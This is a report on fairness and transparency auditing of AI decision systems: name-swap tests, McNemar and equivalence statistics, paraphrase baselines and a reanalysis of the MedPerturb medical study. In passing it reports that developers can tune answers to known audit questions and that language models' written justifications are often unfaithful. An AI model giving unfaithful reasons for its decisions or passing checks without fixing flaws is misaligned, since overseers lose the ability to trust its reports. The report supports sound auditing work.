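# Counterfactual testing, sensitivity analysis and explanation evaluation as checks on AI fairness and transparency

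## What do the three kinds of test check?

Counterfactual testing, sensitivity analysis and explanation evaluation are three ways to examine an automated decision system, such as one that screens job applicants, prices loans or advises patients. In counterfactual testing, a tester changes one aspect of an input, such as the name on a CV, and compares the new output with the old one. Sensitivity analysis is broader. The tester varies the inputs, or the assumptions behind an analysis, and measures how much the output changes. In explanation evaluation, the tester checks whether the reasons given for a decision match what the output actually depends on. Testers use counterfactual testing mostly to check fairness, explanation evaluation mostly to check transparency, and sensitivity analysis for both. "Fairness" and "transparency" each have several definitions in this field, and a system can meet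 one definition but fail another.

### The system as a function

For testing purposes, an AI system is a function f that takes an input x and returns an output f(x). For a loan model, x might be a row of figures (income, debts, years at the current address) and f(x) might be 1 for approval or 0 for refusal. For a language model, both x and f(x) are text. Language models usually involve some randomness, so the same x can produce different answers on different runs. A tester then repeats the query many times and uses the estimated probability of each answer.

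Describing a system only by its inputs and outputs suits a tester who cannot see what happens in between. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, submit them and study the outputs. White-box access adds the system's internals, including the learned numbers (weights) that determine its behaviour. The paper's third category, outside-the-box access, covers documentation, training data and the developer's own test results.

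Black-box access is still useful. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that it is the minimum for an audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system. The tester can also try inputs that no real applicant has yet sent in, and can easily submit the same application a hundred times with one detail changed. This wouldn't work in an investigation of a firm's human recruiters, because a manager shown the same application that many times couldn't be expected to keep answering as if unaware of the test.

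Casper and colleagues are more critical of tests that rely only on querying the model. There are too many possible inputs to test them all. A model with just thirty yes-or-no inputs, for example, has about a billion possible applicants. A finite number of queries can therefore show that a failure exists, but without further assumptions it cannot show that none does, and what testers find depends on what they thought to try. Testers also cannot distinguish the model's behavior from the effects of any filters the developer has added around it. A developer who knows the test questions in advance can also fix the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw.

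### Fairness

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex, age or religion, that a decision should not depend on. Statutes determine which characteristics qualify. For US lending, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, lists race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith use of one's rights under consumer credit law.

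Lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, which means using a rule that burdens one group more, whatever the intent. A lender commits disparate treatment if it marks applicants down for being women. If it instead refuses everyone in part-time work, it may have a disparate impact on women even if nobody there considered sex. The US Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in employment in 1971 and in housing in 2015, though a legitimate justification for the practice can defeat such a claim.

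A proxy is an input that is not a protected attribute but correlates with one, as postcodes do with race in many cities. Because of proxies, a model can still treat groups differently after the protected attribute is deleted from its inputs. For instance, several inputs that each correlate weakly with sex can together identify it quite accurately, and a model trained on them may behave much as if sex were still among its inputs.

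A CFPB rule that took effect in July 2026 narrowed US lending law on this point by removing disparate impact (the "effects test") from the lending regulation. A neutral criterion now counts against a lender only if it works as a proxy "designed or applied with the intention" of helping or hurting people by protected characteristic. The rule may not last, because the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over it in October, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. While it remains in force, whether a neutral criterion counts against a lender depends largely on the lender's intent, which testers can't establish by querying a model.

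Computer scientists mostly work with rates instead of intentions. Measures of group fairness compare how a system's decisions fall on different groups, and the simplest of them, demographic parity, requires equal selection rates. In slightly simplified notation, *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) defines the gap between groups A and B as

$$|P(f(x)=1 \mid A) - P(f(x)=1 \mid B)|$$

and requires it to stay within a small tolerance. The paper also gives a ratio version, the "80% rule", on which one group's selection rate must be at least 0.8 of the other's.

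The paper uses two legal terms in ways that differ from their legal meanings. It calls the ratio "disparate impact", although the ratio does not account for the justification that the legal doctrine allows. It defines "disparate treatment" as the distance between one group's selection rate and the overall rate, which can be large even when nobody has treated anyone differently because of their group. From here on, this report uses both terms in their legal sense.

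Equal selection rates are easy to check, but a firm can achieve them with a poor selection process. It could choose carefully among applicants from group A, pick at random from group B, and match the two rates exactly. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) calls the criterion "seductively straightforward" and goes on to equalised odds, which requires equal error rates. In lending, that means approving the same fraction of black and white borrowers among those who would repay, and the same fraction among those who would not. When repayment rates differ between groups, a lender can meet equalised odds without equal selection rates. If 60% of one group and 30% of another would repay, a lender with perfect foresight makes no errors, but approves 60% of the first group and 30% of the second. Equalised odds is also hard to check in practice, because a lender learns who repays only among the people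 it lent to.

Individual fairness compares people rather than groups. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019) defines it as giving similar predictions to similar individuals. *This Thing Called Fairness* points out that this requires a measure of how similar two people are for the task at hand, and people who disagree about whether a decision was fair will often disagree about that measure. They might disagree, for example, about whether two applicants with the same salary and different postcodes are similar.

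The survey also lists a definition under which a decision is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. The answer depends on what else changes along with the group. In a swap test, the tester changes only the protected attribute, or a signal of it such as a name, and keeps the rest of the input fixed. In a structural counterfactual, the tester also changes the inputs that group membership affects, and so needs a theory of what it affects.

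### Transparency and explanations

A system is transparent to the extent that people can find out what its outputs depend on. *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022) notes that AI practitioners use "explainability" for what regulations call transparency, whereas *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) treats explainability as only one part of transparency requirements, alongside traceability and interpretability. The same paper explains that a system can be opaque even when nothing about it is secret, because experts who have the source code, training data and trained parameters may still be unable to work out how these combine into a decision.

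Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that people subject to power can recognise it as rightful only if they receive reasons they can understand and evaluate, and that measured accuracy does not make up for a lack of such reasons. In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) argue that regulators should rely more on validation, meaning checks that outputs are reliable and consistent, particularly where explaining a system is too costly or technically infeasible. They also warn that poor explanations can create an illusion of understanding. The two positions seem to address different concerns. A patient mostly wants a correct diagnosis, whereas a borrower who has been refused a loan wants a reason they can contest, and a false reason may be worse for that purpose than no reason at all.

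One way to explain a single decision is feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. For example, a borrower might learn that a short credit history counted for −0.2 and salary for +0.1. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and Shapley values are well-known methods for producing these numbers. *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events* (2020) calls both more descriptive than explanations of what would have led to a different outcome.

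The other sort is the counterfactual explanation, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, an applicant learns that an income of £30,000 led to a refusal and that £45,000 would have led to an offer. They define a counterfactual as a case in which certain variables change, all the others stay constant, and the system returns a different score. Ideally the change is as small as possible, which requires a measure of how far apart two situations are. Wachter and colleagues leave the choice of measure open, and they suggest that several varied counterfactuals will often help a person more than the single nearest one.

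One can produce such an explanation without looking inside the model. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) points out that changing the system's inputs and looking at its output lets one observe the counterfactual directly. The result is a fact about the model but not necessarily about the world, so it does not establish that people who earn £45,000 are better at repaying.

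Applicants may also read more into the sentence than it contains. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of an applicant who learns that a balance of $14,000 would secure the loan. She will naturally assume that a higher balance would also secure it and that a small change in her other circumstances while she saves won't matter, but with a complex model either assumption could be wrong.

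Counterfactual explanations and counterfactual tests are easy to confuse because both involve editing an input. Someone producing an explanation starts with the desired output and searches for a change to the input that produces it, while a tester chooses the change in advance and observes its effect on the output.

Language models can also supply written reasons for their decisions, including the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. People compute attributions and counterfactuals by querying the model, but written reasons are part of the model's output, and nothing guarantees that they are connected to whatever produced the decision. Casper and colleagues report that language models' justifications tend not to be faithful. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model's output depends on, and researchers have several competing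 ways to measure it. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person, and a fluent explanation can be highly plausible but unfaithful.

### The example lender

It is hard to tell whether a test of a real system has given the right answer, because nobody knows the right answer independently. An invented lender avoids this problem. Half of its applicants belong to group A and half to group B, and half of each group have a high income. In group A, 80% of applicants live in a favoured postcode, compared with 20% in group B. Within each group, postcode is independent of income. The model never receives the group as an input. It approves applicants who have both a high income and a favoured postcode, and refuses everyone else.

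For 1,000 applicants, the numbers come out as follows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High income, favoured postcode (approved) | 200 | 50 |
| High income, other postcode | 50 | 200 |
| Low income, favoured postcode | 200 | 50 |
| Low income, other postcode | 50 | 200 |
| Total | 500 | 500 |

The lender therefore approves 40% of group A and 10% of group B, a gap of 30 percentage points. The ratio of the two rates is 0.25, far below the 80% rule's threshold of 0.8. Postcode is a fairly strong proxy for group, because guessing each applicant's group from postcode alone would be right 80% of the time.

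Calculating error rates requires a further assumption, because the description does not include who would repay. If everyone with a high income would repay and nobody else would, the lender approves 80% of the good borrowers in group A and 20% of those in group B, which violates equalised odds. If only people with both a high income and a favoured postcode would repay, the same model makes no mistakes, so its error rates are equal across the groups, although it still approves 40% of group A and 10% of group B.

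The lender's rule has two yes-or-no inputs, so there are only four possible applications, and a tester with black-box access could learn the whole rule in four queries. This would not work for a language model, which has far too many possible inputs. The four queries would not reveal the 40% and the 10%, because those figures also depend on who applies.

Counterfactual testing checks whether this lender would have given a refused applicant from group B a different answer if the applicant had belonged to group A. Sensitivity analysis measures how much of the variation in approvals comes from income and how much from postcode. If the lender's refusal letters mention only income, explanation evaluation checks whether that explanation is true.

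## How is a test that swaps only a name or a stated group run?

A swap test checks for disparate treatment by comparing a system's decisions on a matched pair of inputs that differ only in a name or a stated group. Economists tested human employers this way well before anyone tested language models, and most AI versions are still close copies of that design.

### Experiments on human employers

In a correspondence experiment, researchers send fictitious applications to real employers and count the replies. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published the best-known one in 2004. They answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, some under names such as Emily or Greg and others under names such as Lakisha or Jamal. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks, according to *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*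 (2024). *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) also gives the gap as about 3.2 percentage points on a base of 6.5%. Both figures are right, but the first sounds much larger, and AI results are usually reported in percentage points.

Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters (2022) repeated the experiment on a larger scale, sending about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 firms. Later papers quote two different figures for how much distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, give 2.1 percentage points, while Gao and colleagues give 1.6, which is the gap after adjusting for employer and occupation.

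Researchers usually show each recruiter only one version of a résumé to avoid arousing suspicion. They can compare average callback rates, but they don't see how the same recruiter would have treated the other name. A tester can submit both versions to a language model in separate queries and get both decisions.

### Building the pairs and querying the model

The first step is to choose inputs. Gao and colleagues took 6,007 entry-level US job postings and invented four pairs of candidates for each, with schools and past employers suited to the area and industry. After they dropped incomplete postings, 24,024 pairs remained. Keita and colleagues instead started from 2,484 public résumés with no names on them. In both approaches, the candidates should be borderline, because the test can't detect an effect of names on candidates strong enough to get a yes under any name.

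The tester then chooses how to signal the group. The most direct way is to state it, such as in a line giving the candidate's sex at the top of the CV. Few real CVs have such a line, so many testers use names. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 US first names, forty for each of eight combinations of race and sex, and adds surnames strongly associated with one racial group in census data. A long list keeps the result from depending on the peculiarities of a few names. But names also convey education, income and citizenship, as Keita and colleagues note, so a model that marks down one set of names may be reacting to social class as well as race.

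Stating a candidate's group can give a different result from changing only the name. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) tested JEV, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of options instead of writing text. Stating that a candidate was Asian rather than White changed the score by 0.02 points on a 100-point scale, while an Asian name lowered it by 0.11 points relative to a White name.

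Keita and colleagues combined several signals: a name with an honorific, pronouns, a clause about affiliations, and descriptors such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Real résumés also reveal identity in several ways, but combining the signals makes it hard to tell which one the model reacted to. All five models estimated average salaries 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions. The researchers then gave both versions of 300 résumés the same descriptors. The male name, honorific and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing a senior HR expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the original gap, and the descriptors accounted for the rest.

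A model may also fail to recognise the group that a change is meant to signal. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the candidates' groups, the models correctly identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time. They identified the Native American versions 48% of the time and the White ones 8%, mostly because they answered that the group could not be determined. A null result for Native American candidates would therefore be hard to interpret.

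Testers usually build the pairs by filling in a template. Some instead have a language model write the signal into a neutral CV, but *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) warns that the model may also add stereotyped framing, and suggests that people review a sample.

Testers also have to spread the names evenly over the applications. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) describe in detail how they got this wrong in one part of their study. They were checking whether rewording the instructions changed models' ratings of job applicants. Under one rewording, applicants with Black names averaged 3.01 out of 5 and those with White names 3.43, which looks like a serious bias. However, the schedule for assigning names had put the Black names on weaker applications. With an even assignment, the averages were 3.23 and 3.17.

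The query can be very short. Gao and colleagues told each model that it was an HR hiring manager, gave it the firm, job title, location, posting date and one candidate's profile, and asked for a one-word yes or no. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero. Some models vary a lot between runs even on identical inputs, so they need more than one run per CV. When Ul Haq and colleagues had GPT-6 Luna score the same unmodified CVs seven times, about 30% of the candidates whose average scores put them in the top five fell out of it in a typical run.

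Showing the model both versions side by side doesn't work well. Vohra and Ravikiran asked five models to rank four copies of one application under names from four racial groups, with ties allowed, and the models tied them every time. The models also tied every set of copies that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties can't show whether the models treat racial groups equally. The researchers got usable rankings only when they mixed applications of different quality and balanced the names across them.

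### Comparing the decisions

Suppose there are n matched pairs. In some, both candidates get a yes, and in others both get a no. The remaining pairs are discordant. Let b be the number in which only the White-coded candidate gets a yes, and c the number in which only the Black-coded candidate does. The selection-rate gap is

$$\Delta = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{White}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{Black}) = \frac{b-c}{n}$$

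Pairs with two yeses add equally to both rates, so only the discordant pairs affect the gap. For GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model, Gao and colleagues found b = 953 and c = 443 among 24,024 pairs. The gap is 510/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White-coded names.

McNemar's test checks whether chance could produce such an imbalance. If the model had no tendency to favour either group, each discordant pair would be like a coin toss, and 1,396 tosses would give about 698 each way. The test statistic is

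$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{509^2}{1{,}396} \approx 186$$

where subtracting 1 is a small correction for the counts being whole numbers. By chance alone, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so 186 is overwhelming evidence of a difference.

The test assumes that the pairs are independent, which isn't quite true because four pairs share each job posting. Gao and colleagues therefore also resampled whole postings 2,000 times and got a 95% confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points for the gap.

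The gap can be close to zero even when the model often changes its decision, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-oss-120b had 1,382 discordant pairs one way and 1,421 the other, for a gap of only −0.16 points, but its flip rate was nearly 12%, about twice that of GPT-3.5-turbo. The model accepted only 13% of candidates, so over two fifths of the White-coded candidates it accepted would have been rejected under the other name in their pair. This doesn't look like a preference between the groups, but it should still concern applicants. To interpret the flip rate, a tester also needs to know how often a harmless rewording would change the decision (the paraphrase baseline).

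### Results for fourteen models

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only one of the fourteen models to favour White-coded names. Of the other thirteen, which date from 2024 to 2026, nine favoured Black-coded names by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and four showed no statistically significant gap. Two of the nine results lose significance after a correction for testing fourteen models. Results for sex were similar, with ten of the twelve later models tested favouring women and two showing no significant gap. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* describes another experiment in which models also rated women and people of colour more favourably than White men when testers changed only names and pronouns.

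Gao and colleagues suggest that the training developers do after pretraining caused the reversal. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and the contrast between generations depends on a single model from 2023.

The setting was also quite artificial. The models gave one-word answers, and the researchers turned off hidden reasoning in those that reason by default, though employers may well leave it on. When Vohra and Ravikiran turned reasoning on for two models, a small advantage for Black names in hiring ratings shrank by almost 90%. The prompt also contained little of the context that a real employer would supply, and adding such context can change the results.

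Results for one kind of output also may not carry over to another. In Gao and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini answered yes for women 1.85 points more often than for men. In Keita and colleagues' study, the same model estimated salaries $899 higher on average for the male versions, although those versions also had the male-coded descriptors.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

Suppose a tester had run GPT-3.5-turbo on 500 pairs instead of 24,024. At the same rates, there would be about 29 discordant pairs, split roughly 20 to 9. McNemar's statistic would be 10²/29, or about 3.4, which is below the threshold of 3.84. The tester would report no significant difference, even though we know the model favours White-coded names.

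The problem is low statistical power, meaning a low probability of detecting an effect that exists. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a paper about automated grading, gives the smallest effect that a test will detect 80% of the time as 2.8 times the standard error, the typical sampling error of the estimate. For GPT-3.5-turbo, this is about 3 points with 500 pairs and 0.43 points with 24,024. A report of a null result should include the smallest detectable effect, since otherwise readers can't tell whether the model is fair or the test was too small to detect a difference.

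Variation between runs also reduces statistical power. Ul Haq and colleagues found that GPT-6 Luna scored CVs labelled female 0.33 points higher than CVs labelled male, but the difference was not significant. JEV's difference was 0.12 points, which was significant because JEV's scores barely change between runs. A reader who checked only for significance would prefer GPT-6 Luna, even though its scores are less reliable and its estimated bias is larger.

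A very large sample creates the opposite problem. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a paper on what language models can report of their own computation, points out that with more than eleven thousand paired trials, even an effect far too small to matter will be statistically significant. Its solution is an equivalence test. The tester chooses a margin δ and runs two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that the effect is δ or more and one of the hypothesis that it is −δ or less. If both are rejected, the tester concludes that the effect is inside the margin. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −δ and δ.

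For example, GPT-5.4-mini had a gap of −0.14 points in the study by Gao and colleagues, with a 95% interval from −0.48 to +0.21. The 90% interval is then roughly −0.43 to +0.15, which would pass with a margin of half a point but fail with a quarter of a point. Testers should fix the margin before seeing the data, because afterwards anyone can find one that passes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* derives its margins from the data, so it says only that the data rule out effects beyond a certain size and does not declare equivalence.

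Statistics can't determine what the margin should be. Even half a percentage point could mean 5,000 more acceptances in one group than in the other if a system screens a million applicants from each.

Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins from an earlier study of charitable aid that found models rated Black claimants 0.090 points higher on a five-point scale and ranked Asian claimants 0.067 places lower. They tested five models on hiring, lending and medical triage, and none of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. For ratings, they could rule out an effect as large as the earlier one in all three fields, but a smaller effect could still exist. In lending, Black names gained 0.045 points, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.074, which excludes zero (before the correction) but stays below 0.090.

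The ranking tests at first ruled out very little. Adding 12,000 more ranked applications in hiring ruled out a penalty for Black names of more than 0.052 places. In lending and triage, a penalty of up to 0.067 places remains possible.

Another safeguard is a positive control, which checks whether the test can find an effect known to be there. Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings and tried to recover them. They recovered a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. For disparities of 0.10 and 0.05, their estimates were 0.08 and 0.03, but neither was distinguishable from zero. So the controls show that the test would catch a large bias, but they are much less informative about biases of the size in dispute.

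Pavlopoulos (2026) combined these methods in an audit of résumé screening. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, describe it as 30,384 controlled evaluations with positive controls, equivalence tests and prompt variations, and caution that small effects on synthetic résumés do not certify a deployed model. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), whose design closely matches that description, used a different kind of positive control. It first confirmed that three models responded to real differences in candidate quality, since a model that ignored the CV would also show no bias. It then tried to provoke bias with weaker candidates, looser prompts and language about "culture fit", but race and gender effects stayed very small. The models did prefer candidates who seemed more experienced, but most of that preference came from how the résumés were built.

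### When the output should change

So far, any change in the output has counted against the system. This makes sense for a loan decision, but not for every question people ask a language model. Advice on which cancer screenings someone is due should depend partly on their sex, but advice on a sprained ankle should not. If a tester averages over both kinds of question, a model that gives correct sex-specific advice looks biased, and a model that always ignores sex gets a perfect score.

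To deal with this, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender. Before testing, they labelled each pair by whether the difference affects what a correct answer requires, under a policy they developed with experts in the relevant fields. Where the difference has no effect, the two answers should have the same recommendations, assumptions and tone, though not necessarily the same words. They evaluate the remaining pairs separately, to check that the model still adapts when it should. The labels depend on the experts' judgement, and experts may disagree about whether a characteristic is medically relevant.

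Open-ended answers are also harder to compare than yes-or-no answers. Demir and colleagues use a reward model, a model trained to score answers as people would, but it gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt described a white or male person. To avoid this bias, they take the answer written for one person, change the words that refer to the person's group, and score it under the same prompt as the other answer. Any remaining difference in score then comes from the answers. They found that standard reinforcement learning improved answers overall but widened the differences in quality between groups. Their own training method narrowed those differences, and the models still adapted their answers where the group was relevant.

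### A swap test on the example lender

For the example lender, group membership should make no difference, so any discordant pair would count against it. The tester takes the 1,000 applicants, relabels each as a member of the other group, and leaves income and postcode unchanged. Group is not an input to the model, so all 1,000 decisions stay the same. As a result, b, c, the gap and the flip rate are all zero, and McNemar's statistic can't be calculated because its denominator is zero.

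The tester can check all four possible applications, so low power does not explain the result. Relabelling has exactly zero effect, which would pass an equivalence test with any margin. The lender still approves 40% of group A and 10% of group B. The test does not detect this 30-point gap because it comes entirely from postcodes, and a relabelled applicant from group B keeps her old postcode.

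## How can a tester separate the effect of the group from the effect of the wording?

A flip rate includes every decision that changes after an edit, whatever the reason. If a language model gives a different diagnosis when a tester changes "male" to "female", the cause may be the patient's sex, the new wording or ordinary randomness. To tell these apart, the tester has to measure how often the answer changes when the group stays the same.

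### Why an edit to text changes more than the group

A tester can change a patient's sex in a written case by replacing the word "male", the pronouns or the name, and each edit gives the model different words. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) call such an edit a compound treatment, a term from causal inference, because it combines the attribute with one way of writing it. The tester therefore measures the average effect of the edits made, which may not be the effect of sex itself.

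Changes to a prompt that shouldn't matter can strongly affect a language model's output. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing the separator between the examples in a prompt can move accuracy by 30 points. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, an older open model, were 45 points apart. *Brittlebench* (2026) finds that newer commercial frontier models are similarly susceptible to small changes in their input.

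Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates, and found that rigid answer matching often marked correct answers wrong because the model had used a synonym. This objection applies less to swap tests that ask for a yes or no, because those answers leave little room for synonyms.

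Answers can also vary between runs of an identical prompt, even at a temperature of zero, because the software that runs large models is not strictly deterministic. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, includes controls for both problems. The researchers sent the same 500 cases to Gemini 3 Flash twice at temperature zero to measure the flip rate from repetition alone. They also replaced names with others from the same group, such as Keisha with Aaliyah, to measure the effect of changing the name while keeping race and sex the same.

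The example lender needs neither control. Its inputs have no wording to vary, and it always gives the same application the same decision, so both baselines are zero.

### A paraphrase of the same size

Yang and colleagues compare each swap with a paraphrase that changes about the same amount of text. They first make the swap and calculate what share of the original's tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes) it changed. They then give GPT-5.2 up to fifty attempts to reword the original without altering its meaning, aiming to change the same share of tokens to within half a percentage point. In one case, about a woman whose arms ache when she sneezes, the gender swap changed one of 58 tokens. The paraphrase also changed one, turning a "somewhat intense ache" into a "fairly intense ache". Finally, they give the original, the swapped version and the paraphrase to the model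 under test.

The matching matters because more extensive rewordings cause more flips. Paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens reversed Llama 3.1 8B's advice on whether a patient could manage at home 6% of the time, and those that changed 60% reversed it 14% of the time. If a tester compared a one-word swap with a thorough rewrite, the baseline would be too high and the tester could miss a real group effect.

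The flip rate itself is a coarse measure. If a model's probability of answering yes falls from 0.95 to 0.85 after a swap, something has changed, but the most likely answer is still yes. Yang and colleagues therefore also measure the distance between the two sets of probabilities. One of their measures is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k P(k)\log_2\frac{P(k)}{M(k)}+\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k Q(k)\log_2\frac{Q(k)}{M(k)}$$

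where P and Q are the probabilities of each answer k before and after the edit, and M is their average. It is 0 when nothing changes and 1 when the two sets have no answer in common. For the fall from 0.95 to 0.85 it is about 0.02. In simulations, this measure reliably detected moderate effects that the flip rate mostly missed. However, it requires the model's probabilities for its next token, which testers can't get for some commercial models, and it does not suit long written answers.

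For each case i, the comparison with the baseline is then

$$\Delta_i=\text{JSD}(\text{original}_i,\text{swapped}_i)-\text{JSD}(\text{original}_i,\text{paraphrased}_i)$$

A one-sided paired t-test checks whether swapping the group changes the output more, on average, than paraphrasing does. Pairing helps because some cases are sensitive to any edit, which raises both the swap effect and the paraphrase effect. For flip rates, Yang and colleagues resample the cases many times and check how often the swap's flip rate no longer exceeds the paraphrase's.

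The first test of this method used 919 diagnostic questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, after removing those in which the patient's sex was clinically relevant. A DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters changed 14.9% of its answers after the gender swap and 14.1% after the paraphrase. The difference is well within what chance could produce (p = 0.27).

The result was different for a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters. It changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.038). Rewording alone could account for most of the flips, but the swap still produced about 13 more in 919 questions. The abstract gives only the smaller model's figures, so a reader could easily conclude that the gender effect vanished.

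### The MedPerturb dispute

Yang and colleagues then used the method to re-examine a finding from *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), which compared four language models with 36 medical students. A language model edited written patient cases, which excluded conditions tied to one sex. Some edits swapped or removed the patient's gender, and others made the patient sound uncertain or added "colorful" language such as exclamations. The models and the students answered three yes-or-no questions about each case: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they needed further resources such as a lab test.

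They concluded that the edits to gender and style influenced the models more than the students. They also found that changing the format to AI-written summaries and dialogues affected the students' answers more than the models'. No student saw two versions of the same case, so differences between students should have made the human answers look less stable than they were. This strengthens the conclusion about gender and style.

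The measure of stability is a weaker point. Gourabathina and colleagues used mutual information, which is how much the answer to the original case reveals about the answer to the edited one:

$$\text{MI}=\sum_{a,b}P(a,b)\ln\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Here a and b are the two answers, and a higher value is supposed to mean more stable decisions. But mutual information is also low when nearly all the answers are the same. A model that answers yes to 99 cases out of 100 and never changes an answer has a mutual information of 0.056. A student who answers yes to half the cases and changes one answer in five gets 0.19, which makes the student more than three times as stable as the model by this measure. The example is realistic, because the smaller Llama model in the reanalysis recommended further resources in 99% of the original cases. The reported contrast between models and students may therefore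 partly reflect how lopsided the models' answers were.

Yang and colleagues reanalysed 100 of the cases with two Llama 3.1 models. Four kinds of edit, three questions, five measures and two models gave 120 tests against the matched paraphrase. Only five were significant after correction for multiple testing, and all five involved colourful language and the smaller model. None of the gender edits had a significant effect, even when the baseline was instead a fixed, irrelevant sentence about a family member coming to the appointment.

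For gender, 98% of the paraphrases matched within the tolerance. Matching was much harder for the style edits, which typically changed more than half of the tokens. Paraphrases that missed their target always changed too little, so the remaining effect of colourful language may be somewhat overstated.

The reanalysis included no new answers from people and left out two of the original four models, GPT-4 and a specialised medical model, so it doesn't refute the claim that models' answers shift more than students' answers do. It does undermine the idea that gender in particular causes the shifts. With only a hundred cases, though, it could have missed a modest gender effect. As a positive control, Yang and colleagues asked the models whether the patient was male, and the gender swap flipped 87% and 96% of the answers. This shows that the method can detect a very large effect, but leaves open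 whether it would detect a moderate one.

Yang and colleagues also repeated each query without paraphrasing it, taking ten samples per prompt to measure randomness. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit's effect exceeded the variation from repetition, including a gender swap on two questions for the 70B model. Twelve of those 14 did not exceed the paraphrase baseline. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the drop may come from differences between the two statistical tests, but a tester who relied on repetition alone would probably have reported many effects that any rewording could produce.

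### What a paraphrase baseline can hide

In a medical case, for example, a seemingly harmless paraphrase can alter the emphasis or make the patient sound less reliable, and the model may be right to answer differently. Such changes in the answer raise the baseline and make a real group effect harder to detect.

A comparison of flip rates also ignores the direction of the flips. The table shows three invented models, each tested on 1,000 matched pairs.

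| | Only group A's version gets a yes | Only group B's version gets a yes | Selection-rate gap | Flip rate, group swap | Flip rate, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 90 | 10 | 8 points | 10% | 10% |
| Model Y | 50 | 50 | 0 | 10% | 2% |
| Model Z | 50 | 50 | 0 | 10% | 10% |

Model X clearly favours group A, but swapping the group flips its decisions no more often than paraphrasing does, so a test that compares only flip rates would miss the bias. Model Y's decisions flip far more often when the group is swapped than when the text is reworded, but an audit of average selection rates would miss this because the flips cancel out. Model Z is unstable under any edit. To tell the three apart, a tester needs both the gap in selection rates between groups and the paraphrase flip rate as a baseline.

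This problem may also affect Yang and colleagues' reanalysis of DiscrimEval, a set of scenarios in which a model recommends a yes-or-no decision about a person. Llama 3.1 70B's log-odds of a yes were on average 1.00 higher when the person was Black rather than white, enough to raise a 50% probability to 73%. None of the 14 demographic comparisons differed significantly from the paraphrase baseline. But the tests compared only the size of the changes, not their direction, so they could have missed a consistent shift in one direction like Model X's.

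When there is a prior suspicion about direction, Yang and colleagues recommend a regression instead:

$$\text{change in log-odds}_i=\beta d_i+\varepsilon_i$$

where d is +1 if the swap makes the person female and −1 if it makes the person male, ε is whatever the swap doesn't explain, and β is the average shift from making the person female. They applied this to 4,472 professional biographies from a dataset called Bias-in-Bios, asking two Qwen3 models whether each person was a professor or a nurse. For the larger model, β was about −0.49, which means that a swap to female cut the odds of "professor" by almost 40%. The effect was overwhelmingly significant, but the swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase did, because the model was usually very sure of the profession. A tester who looked only at flips might reasonably have called this model unbiased.

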